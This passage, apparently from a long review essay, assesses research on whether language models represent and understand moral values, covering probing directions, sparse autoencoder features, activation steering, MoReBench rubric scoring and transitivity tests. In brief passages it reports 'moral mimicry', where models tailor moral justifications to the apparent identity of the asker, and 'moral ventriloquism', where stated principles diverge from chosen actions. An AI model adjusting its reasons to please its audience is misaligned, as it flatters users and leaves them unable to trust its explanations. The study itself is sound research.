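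However, the separation was often slight. The median AUC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where guessing would give 0.50. Similarity to seed words, the weakest detector in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, scored 0.51 to 0.59. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.82 for loyalty on Reddit comments when Chen and colleagues asked it directly.

Even these modest figures come from the best layer for each model and foundation, which Yu and colleagues chose after seeing the results. They considered only layers where comments that expressed the foundation scored higher than the comparison group. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, those comments scored lower at an average of 33 per cent of layers. Choosing the layer using half of the comments and measuring the separation on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

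The comparison group is also unclear. The paper variously describes it as comments without the foundation's label, non-moral comments and "Social Norm" posts, although the Reddit corpus has no label for breaches of convention. If the group was mostly non-moral comments, a direction that only distinguishes moral from non-moral comments could separate it from the loyalty comments.

The models may still contain more information about loyalty than these directions capture. The activation at the last token of a long comment may carry little information about a moral remark near the beginning, and a direction built from single sentences may work poorly on arguments or jokes. A low AUC therefore shows that this direction detects loyalty poorly, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

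How the scenarios were made could also have affected the directions. In a check, 39 participants judged the behaviour in the generated scenarios about as wrong as the behaviour in the originals. But the scenarios for different foundations differed in tone. When tone was scored automatically from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the loyalty scenarios averaged 0.21, the authority scenarios −0.19 and the convention scenarios 0.01. The loyalty direction may therefore partly reflect positive words, and the authority direction negative ones.

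### Breaking a direction into features

A direction for care could combine several simpler things, such as injury, grief and kindness to children. Yu and colleagues looked for these with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a short sum:

activation ≈ baseline + strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

Each feature is a fixed direction. The autoencoder for the instruction-tuned Llama model has about 131,000 features but uses only 64 of them for each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often responds to something people can name.

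For each foundation, the researchers took the ten features closest to its direction at each layer they examined. GPT-5.1 then described each feature based on the web passages that activated it most strongly. Five people checked the descriptions that mentioned a moral foundation. One feature linked to care responded to graphic accounts of physical suffering, such as a passage about maggots killing rabbits. Another responded to accounts of tragedies and collective trauma.

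Other features seem to respond more to surface cues than to moral concepts. One feature linked to authority responded to polite expert advice, including a passage about getting rid of clutter, and another responded to job titles containing "assistant", such as "assistant professor". Even the feature for suffering may respond to the subject of suffering whether or not anyone has done wrong. The researchers could not confidently link any feature to loyalty, which they attribute to the limited number of web pages they used.

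### Pushing activations along a direction

To test whether the models use the directions, Yu and colleagues steered each model while it answered a moral foundations questionnaire. They pushed the activation forwards or backwards along a foundation's direction by up to a fifth of the activation's usual length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the push. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact, with accuracy falling by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models that also took a general knowledge test.

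Changes can be proportional to the strength of the push and still be tiny. The published slopes for Mistral are 0.13 for the base model and 2.62 for the instruction-tuned one. At the strongest push, these correspond to changes of about 0.03 and 0.52 points on a five-point scale. The base model's change would make no practical difference to an answer, but it can count as a success because the test measures how well the changes fit a straight line.

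The result of 68 out of 70 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a small push in almost any direction is likely to have a roughly proportional effect, just as a short piece of a smooth curve looks straight. Each model has dozens of layers, and the researchers picked the layer with the steepest increase among those that fitted a straight line well. A random direction might therefore pass the same test fairly often. The main results don't include random directions for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect is due to the moral content of the directions.

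Those results also include only the score for the foundation that matches each direction. If pushing a model along the loyalty direction made it agree with every statement, its loyalty score would rise along with all the others.

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues built a direction from authority to care and used it to steer the models' answers to a Schwartz values questionnaire, correcting for a general tendency to agree. Moral psychology predicts that a push towards care should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower those for tradition and conformity. Scores changed in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of 84 cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, but the cases were not independent, since some scores combined others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

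Other interventions also suggest that models use some of their moral information. Steering with the ten sparse features closest to a moral foundation's direction usually changed questionnaire answers more than steering with the direction itself. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci made models reason more often within a chosen ethical framework by blocking selected pathways inside them.

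None of these experiments shows that a model uses a moral direction when it labels a text. Answering a questionnaire about whether loyalty matters is a different task from recognising an appeal to loyalty in someone else's comment. A direct test would remove the loyalty direction from a model's activations while it labels Reddit comments. If the model relies on that direction, it should miss more of the loyalty comments, while its labels for care should hardly change. Removing random directions as a control would show how much the labelling suffers when any direction is removed.

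### Whether the foundations form the predicted groups

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the foundations of care and fairness, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, will form another. If models represented the foundations in a stable way, different studies should find similar groupings.

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, found an arrangement consistent with the theory in several mid-sized models. Probes could detect the foundations most easily in activations from the middle layers. Those activations also predicted how wrong people judged an act to be, and their pattern of similarities resembled that in the brain's posterior cingulate cortex.

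The paper takes this as a sign that people and models share a basis for moral evaluation. But the resemblance only requires both to treat the same scenarios as similar. Both could group scenarios about injuries together just because of their shared subject, even if people and models evaluate those scenarios quite differently.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for the five moral foundations and liberty on three base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones on similar topics, all generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average cosine similarity between the six probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions built in the same way for non-moral concepts. This suggests that the moral directions are distinct but have something in common, which could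 be moral relevance or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, emotional intensity.

The three studies disagree about the arrangement:

| Study | How the foundations relate |
|---|---|
| Karami and colleagues | A hierarchy consistent with the theory |
| Yu and colleagues | Loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14 models; sanctity stands apart in 12; fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 |
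| Reblitz-Richardson | No sign of the two predicted groups; care and sanctity pair up most consistently |

Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have confirmed the prediction even if it were true. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten. The other differences could come from the choice of models, example texts or comparison texts. For instance, using neutral sentences for comparison can produce a different direction for the same foundation than using breaches of convention. Researchers would need to vary these choices one at a time before treating the arrangement as a fact about how models organise morality.

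Loyalty and authority nearly merge, which also qualifies the conclusion that models distinguish all five foundations. Yu and colleagues present the separate directions as support for the theory against accounts that reduce morality to harm. But people use different words for cruelty and blasphemy whichever theory is right, so a model trained on their writing would probably separate the two.

### A map of morality or of how people talk

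Yu and colleagues report that models organise moral content internally and that changing this organisation changes the models' answers. They conclude that the models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language", where a stochastic parrot is a system that only recombines familiar wording.

An obvious objection is that very good mimicry would produce both findings. A system trained to predict text needs to organise it. The words that tend to follow a complaint about betrayal differ from those that follow a complaint about cruelty, so separating the two improves the predictions. The model could therefore learn a detailed map of how people talk about morality. This map would have distinct regions for the foundations, and steering the model towards one of them would produce answers typical of people who talk that way.

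The evidence counts against the crudest form of mimicry, in which a model links particular words to particular answers without any more general representation. Directions built from one-sentence scenarios carried over to Reddit comments, though only weakly. Emotional tone alone also could not explain the instruction-tuned model's verdicts in the study by Konrad and colleagues. At the layer where moral framing aligned most closely with the answer, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music or weather barely aligned with the answer at all.

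A better test would use texts whose moral words don't match their moral content. Researchers could build a care direction from ordinary scenarios and check whether it ranks the dog in the snow above the ice cream sales, and whether a loyalty direction responds differently to "He betrayed us" and "He never betrayed us". They would need many such pairs and would have to choose the layer in advance. If the directions passed, they would reflect something about the situation described, not just the vocabulary. The model could still have learned entirely from text what cold does to dogs and what people say about owners who leave them outside.

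## What it would mean for a model to understand the values it detects

Learning about morality from text doesn't rule out understanding it. Most people have never seen a dog freeze but know it can happen because someone told them. Understanding depends on what a person or a model can do with such knowledge. The sentence "They left the dog in the snow all night" helps distinguish three abilities.

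| Ability | What it requires | In the case of the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Reporting the value that a text expresses | The model labels the sentence as care |
| Understanding | Knowing why the value applies and using that reason in new cases | The model explains that the dog could freeze, withdraws the label if the dog had a heated kennel, and applies the same reason to a parrot in a hot car |
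| Moral competence | Giving acceptable moral answers because of the considerations that make them right | The owner asks what to do, and the model advises bringing the dog in because it would suffer |

Matching words against a list that puts "snow" under care would be enough to recognise the value in this sentence, and it requires no understanding. An F1 score measures only recognition, so a high score doesn't show whether a model has the other two abilities.

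In an influential account, the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes moral understanding from moral knowledge. Someone who hears from a reliable friend that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. According to Hills, a person who understands can follow someone else's explanation, explain the matter in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. These new cases matter most for language models, because a memorised explanation can sound as good as one the speaker has worked out.

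Hills defines understanding through abilities, so researchers can test for it without knowing whether a model has feelings. Sentimentalists would object, because they hold that moral judgement rests on emotion. If they are right, no test of a model's answers could establish full moral understanding. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would be a counterexample to their view.

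### An outsider who labels values correctly

Suppose an anthropologist lives for years in a community with strict rules about food. She can tell which remarks appeal to purity. She correctly predicts that people will refuse to eat from a pot that has touched forbidden meat, and can explain why. She also thinks the rules are pointless and ignores them at home.

The anthropologist recognises a value that she doesn't hold. In one sense she also understands it, since she can explain why the community considers the pot unclean and extend its judgements to new cases. Hills's account is about understanding why something really is wrong. The anthropologist lacks that kind of understanding because she doesn't believe that eating from the pot would be wrong. A detector only has to understand why a text appeals to purity, so it can detect the appeal without any commitment to purity.

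The philosopher John McDowell doubted that a complete outsider could learn to apply a community's moral concepts. The cases that the community calls unclean or disloyal may have nothing in common except that they matter to its members in a certain way, so an observer has to see the point of the concept to apply it to new cases. Bernard Williams accepted this but argued that a sympathetic observer can see the point through imagination, without sharing the value. If Williams is right, we can judge whether a language model has anything equivalent to that imagination by how well it handles new cases.

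In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) similarly distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them in models, and believe that models are much better at understanding them. Lazar calls the two abilities analytical and practical competence. People can also have one without the other. They may know exactly what is right and not do it, or reliably do the right thing without being able to explain it.

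A model that appears not to understand moral values may sometimes understand them but not be committed to them. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This is a bad sign in an adviser, whose reasons should not depend on who is listening. But an anthropologist could do the same because she understands several communities, and a model needs that skill to detect values in text.

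### The argument from imitation

The main reason for doubting that models understand values is how they learn. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models learn from a vast amount of text in which people make and defend moral judgements.
2. A model that only imitated this text would give the same good answers as one that understood it.
3. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation.
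4. A model's good answers therefore don't show that it understands.

In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

An earlier version of the argument was about Delphi, a 2021 model that judged short descriptions of everyday situations. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that its training paired each situation *s* with a human judgement *j*. They assume that training made the recorded judgements as probable as possible, by maximising

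sum over all pairs of log *p*(*j* | *s*)

A model that perfectly reproduced people's moral judgements would give roughly the same answers as a poll of those people. Talat and colleagues conclude that one can't expect such a model to do more than mimic them. Delphi's training data also mixed moral judgements with other kinds. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but not a moral judgement.

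They also argue that an average of opinions can't replace ethics, because moral views develop through debate and dissent. A model that averaged opinion in a slave-owning society would probably have approved of slavery. This is a serious objection to a system that tells people what is right, but a weaker one to a detector, which is meant to report how readers would interpret a text, including readers who are morally mistaken.

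The claim about mimicry is less convincing, because a training objective doesn't determine how a model meets it. A model could match a poll on familiar situations by memorising the answers, but it might have to learn which features people respond to, and why, to match the poll on thousands of new situations.

The weakest step of the argument is therefore the claim that an imitator would give the same answers. It is plausible for a famous dilemma and much less so for a new one. Bayes' theorem makes the difference explicit:

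odds of understanding after a good answer = odds before × P(good answer | understanding) / P(good answer | imitation)

Suppose a model is at first equally likely to understand moral values or only to imitate understanding. If both kinds of model would answer a runaway-trolley question well 95 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and a good answer leaves the odds unchanged. If a model with understanding would handle an unfamiliar case well 90 per cent of the time and an imitator only 30 per cent, the ratio is 3, and a good answer raises the odds of understanding to three to one. These numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of questions matters more than the quality of the answers.

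### Questions that an imitator should get wrong

Haas and colleagues propose tests based on this idea. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the main ones. It is a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where their co-author Joshua May teaches.

Some questions should be adversarial, meaning they are new to the model and a guess based on familiar text is likely to be wrong. In one example, a man becomes both father and half-brother to the same child through artificial insemination. This case shares a lot of vocabulary with discussions of incest, so a model relying on vocabulary might condemn it for a reason that doesn't apply.

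Researchers should also repeat each scenario with different wording and formats. Haas and colleagues mention a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

Other tests look for positive evidence of competence by changing one feature of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's answer should therefore change when the party is added, but not when only the day of the week changes. It would be hard to pass a long series of such tests by imitation alone. This is close to Hills's requirement that people who understand a reason can apply it in new cases.

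Few studies have tested models this way. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models:

| What the papers did | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Tested verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Tested whether the model weighed the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether the model recognised that it needed more information | 3 |
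| Made the model find the relevant details in raw information | 1 |

Most of these papers therefore measured performance. They could show that a model's verdicts were bad, but a good result couldn't distinguish understanding from imitation unless the cases were new to the model.

### Applying the argument to people

People also learn morality from what others say. A student who gives a polished answer about the trolley problem may be repeating a lecture, and nobody can look inside the student to check. If a model's good answers don't prove understanding because it could be imitating the text it learned from, people's good answers don't seem to prove it either.

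This reply is right about familiar questions, which is why good teachers set new ones. It also defeats any argument that models can't understand morality *because* they learned it from text. But the facsimile problem remains. Models are trained on far more text than any student has read, including most published dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a question that would be new to a student may not be new to a model.

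We also have evidence about people beyond their answers. They live with the consequences of what they say, and their friends can watch how they behave over many years. People's moral views are often incoherent, but Lazar argues that laws, social pressure and ordinary human psychology keep this incoherence in check, while models may lack such supports. This is his reply to the complaint that tests of coherence hold AI to a higher standard than people. It is a good reason to demand more of a model before relying on it, but it doesn't show that a model understands less than a person who gives the same answers to the same new questions.

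If a model's choices didn't match the reasons it gave for them, that would be direct evidence of imitation. Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models and report that some of them justified their choices with universal principles but chose actions that the researchers classed at a lower stage of moral reasoning. They call the wider pattern "moral ventriloquism". However, Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at different stages can defend the same action. The evidence would be stronger if the models had chosen actions that their own stated principles ruled out.

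### Scoring models against philosophers' rubrics

If verdicts reveal little, researchers can score a model's reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, does this with 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent has to decide how to act. For example, a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

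For each dilemma, one of 53 experts, most of whom had doctorates, wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed it. Each criterion had a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for a critically important point. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then judged which criteria each answer met. When the researchers compared candidate judges with human experts, this model had an F1 of at least 0.76 for every group of answers.

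The main results cover the reasoning models produce before their final answer, or summaries of that reasoning where the developer hides the original. The table gives the average for 14 models from 2025.

| What the criteria check | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 53% |
| Reasoning clearly | 54% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 48% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50% |
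| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81% |

(The text of the paper gives lower averages, including 41.5 per cent for weighing considerations, but these don't match its results for individual models.)

A failure in a case about AI chess tutors illustrates what Hills has in mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't connect reliance on the tutor with weaker independent thinking and therefore worse results in the next tournament, but GPT-5-mini did. The higher score for avoiding harm is less impressive than it looks, because an answer can avoid harmful advice by offering hardly any advice.

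The scores also depend on how much a model writes. In three of the five model families with several sizes, the smallest model did best, probably because it spelled out more steps. A larger model may consider the same points without writing them down, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed something.

### Asking the models to write the rubrics

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench underestimates models because it gives them a different task from the one the philosophers did. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models wrote an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, following the philosophers' instructions. They used GPT-oss-120b to judge how many of the philosophers' points the models' rubrics covered, giving more weight to more important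 points.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered in its rubric | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three leading models' answers omitted many considerations that the models knew of, just as a sensible adviser doesn't mention everything. This supports Zhu and Lazar's claim that an omission in an open answer doesn't prove ignorance.

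The small models' results are harder to interpret. On average, the leading models beat them by 15 points in open answers but by only three in writing rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of the considerations. But writing rubrics may simply be an easy test, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters nearly matches the best models available. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, an irrelevant text lowered the same model's chance of choosing the better action by up to 30 percentage points, so a model can evidently cover 81 per cent of the philosophers' points and still have poor moral judgement.

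Writing a rubric is easier than writing an analysis. A rubric can list considerations that pull in opposite directions without weighing them, and because coverage measures only recall, irrelevant items do not lower the score. The judge also applied a looser standard to rubrics. It decided whether an open answer met a criterion, but for a rubric it decided whether the same underlying moral point appeared somewhere in the list. Generic items such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" might match many of the criteria for almost any dilemma. Researchers could measure this by scoring each model's rubric against the philosophers' rubric for an unrelated case. If the small models still covered 60 or 70 per cent, most of their success would come from generic points.

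Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the models included and 2,542 that only the philosophers included, a ratio of 2.26. Of the models' extra points, 2,559 were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and 829 were about admitting uncertainty. If both categories are removed from both counts, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The philosophers more often mentioned specific consequences, such as damage to someone's career, and the models more often mentioned deception and dignity.

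Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the philosophers' criteria are too specific. For example, a criterion might require a "suitable and humane" solution, which combines two demands. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 per cent of the criteria as breaking MoReBench's own rule that most good answers should be able to meet them. It then generated more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 per cent.

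Some criteria probably were unfair, since MoReBench requires one point per criterion. But a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet. If the original required an answer to explain how a consideration affects the decision, and the new version requires only a mention, the change removes the part that tests understanding. After the rewrite, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Their scores had also been close before the rewrite, at 69.7 and 70.2, so we can't learn much from either version about which model reasons better.

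Models did most of the judging at every stage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised the criteria, and their scores were among those that rose afterwards. Both models may have preferred wording that models tend to use, even if they did not favour themselves. The check of GPT-oss-120b against human experts covered only whether answers met the original criteria, not whether two rubrics make the same moral point.

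Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't show whether models give their answers for the right reasons, and that without people doing the same analysis task, nobody can tell whether 60 per cent is above or below human level. MoReBench includes a small human comparison, in which experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. The analyses intended to be of high quality scored an average of 0.53, and a second group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55. The printed formula leaves the scale unclear, so 0.53 could mean about half or about three quarters of the available weight. In either case, good human reasoning fell well short of a perfect score, so it is unwise to treat the models' missing points as proof of incompetence.

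### People who prefer a model's advice

Other researchers have asked people which moral reasoning they find better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people rated a language model's explanations of why certain acts were wrong above explanations written by other people. The difference was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of convention. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that people rated a model's moral advice at least as highly as an expert ethicist's advice, which, according to UAB Reporter, came from the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*.

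These results are good evidence that people find models' moral advice convincing, but poor evidence of understanding, because a good imitator would also produce convincing explanations. Lazar notes that length and style often sway such ratings, and the assessors in the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues rated professional philosophers no higher than other people. If readers can't tell expert reasoning from ordinary reasoning, their preference for a model's answers doesn't show that the model reasons like an expert.

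People in the 2024 study could also tell which explanations came from the model, so its explanations must have had a recognisable style, which may account for some of its advantage. Aharoni and colleagues suggest a harder test that compares models with people trained in ethics.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a more general risk they call "linguistic pareidolia", which is perceiving a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. The comparison explains why the impression that a model understands is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the impression is false.

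### Whether a model's choices fit together

A person who weighs values should be able to say which of two wrongs is worse, and their judgements should be consistent. If they judge betrayal worse than blasphemy and blasphemy worse than cheating, they should also judge betrayal worse than cheating. Their choices must have this property, called transitivity, for a ranking to explain them.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity between January and April 2026. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing that covered seven principles: liberty and the five moral foundations, with care split into physical and emotional care. Each model judged which act was worse in all 21 possible pairs, at six levels of severity and with the two acts in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.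 The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

| Requirement for a set of choices | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| For every pair, the model follows one ranking with a probability of at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
| For every pair, it follows one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

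GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the 0.5 requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and the 0.9 requirement in 6. The mixture matters because Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should accommodate several moral outlooks. A model that switched between consistent outlooks would fail the test for a single ranking but pass this one.

A score of 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. The 21 choices can come out in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways, and only 7! = 5,040 of these fit a ranking. A model that chose at random would therefore pass about once in 400 sets.

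Some failures may also be harmless. Suppose a model treats betrayal, blasphemy and cheating as equally bad, but tiny biases give it a probability of 0.51 for betrayal over blasphemy, 0.51 for blasphemy over cheating and 0.51 for cheating over betrayal. It fails the 0.5 requirement, even though treating the three as equally bad is coherent.

The effect of order is more troubling. Swapping the two acts changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the swap and second from last after it. People's moral judgements also shift with order, so this alone doesn't distinguish models from people, but it does show that the models' choices depended partly on something other than the values involved.

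When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty at or near the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Reporting only averages can therefore make a model appear to have a hierarchy of values that it never follows.

Passing the test wouldn't establish competence either. A program that always chose the longer sentence would make perfectly transitive choices that had nothing to do with morality. The researchers acknowledge that transitivity is necessary but not sufficient. They also had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, so models that reason before answering might do better.

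Lazar describes another test of coherence, in which his research group wrote sets of seven statements with one morally important feature gradually increasing, then had models choose between each statement and unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as the feature increases. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a base model that had only learned to predict text. Further training evidently makes models' values more coherent, but not fully coherent.

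Libert and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that have to act. They set four conditions:

- **Stability.** Rewording a situation shouldn't change what the agent does.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stakes rise, the agent may change its decision once but shouldn't go back and forth. In one scenario, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises from a small fee to half her monthly pension.
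- **Decisiveness.** The agent should make the same decision nearly every time it faces the same situation.
- **Pareto viability.** The agent should choose an option that everyone affected prefers and that the rules explicitly permit.

None of the nine models met these conditions across all three scenarios. Libert and colleagues take this as a sign that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. That conclusion goes too far, because the main scenarios were designed so that either choice was defensible. A thoughtful person might decide such a case differently on different days, and that isn't clearly a moral failing.

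The conditions also differ in how much they reveal about understanding, and Pareto viability comes closest to testing whether an agent responds to reasons. An agent that never acted without a manager's approval, whatever the danger, would be perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive. It would fail only on Pareto viability, in cases where waiting helps nobody and the rules allow it to act.
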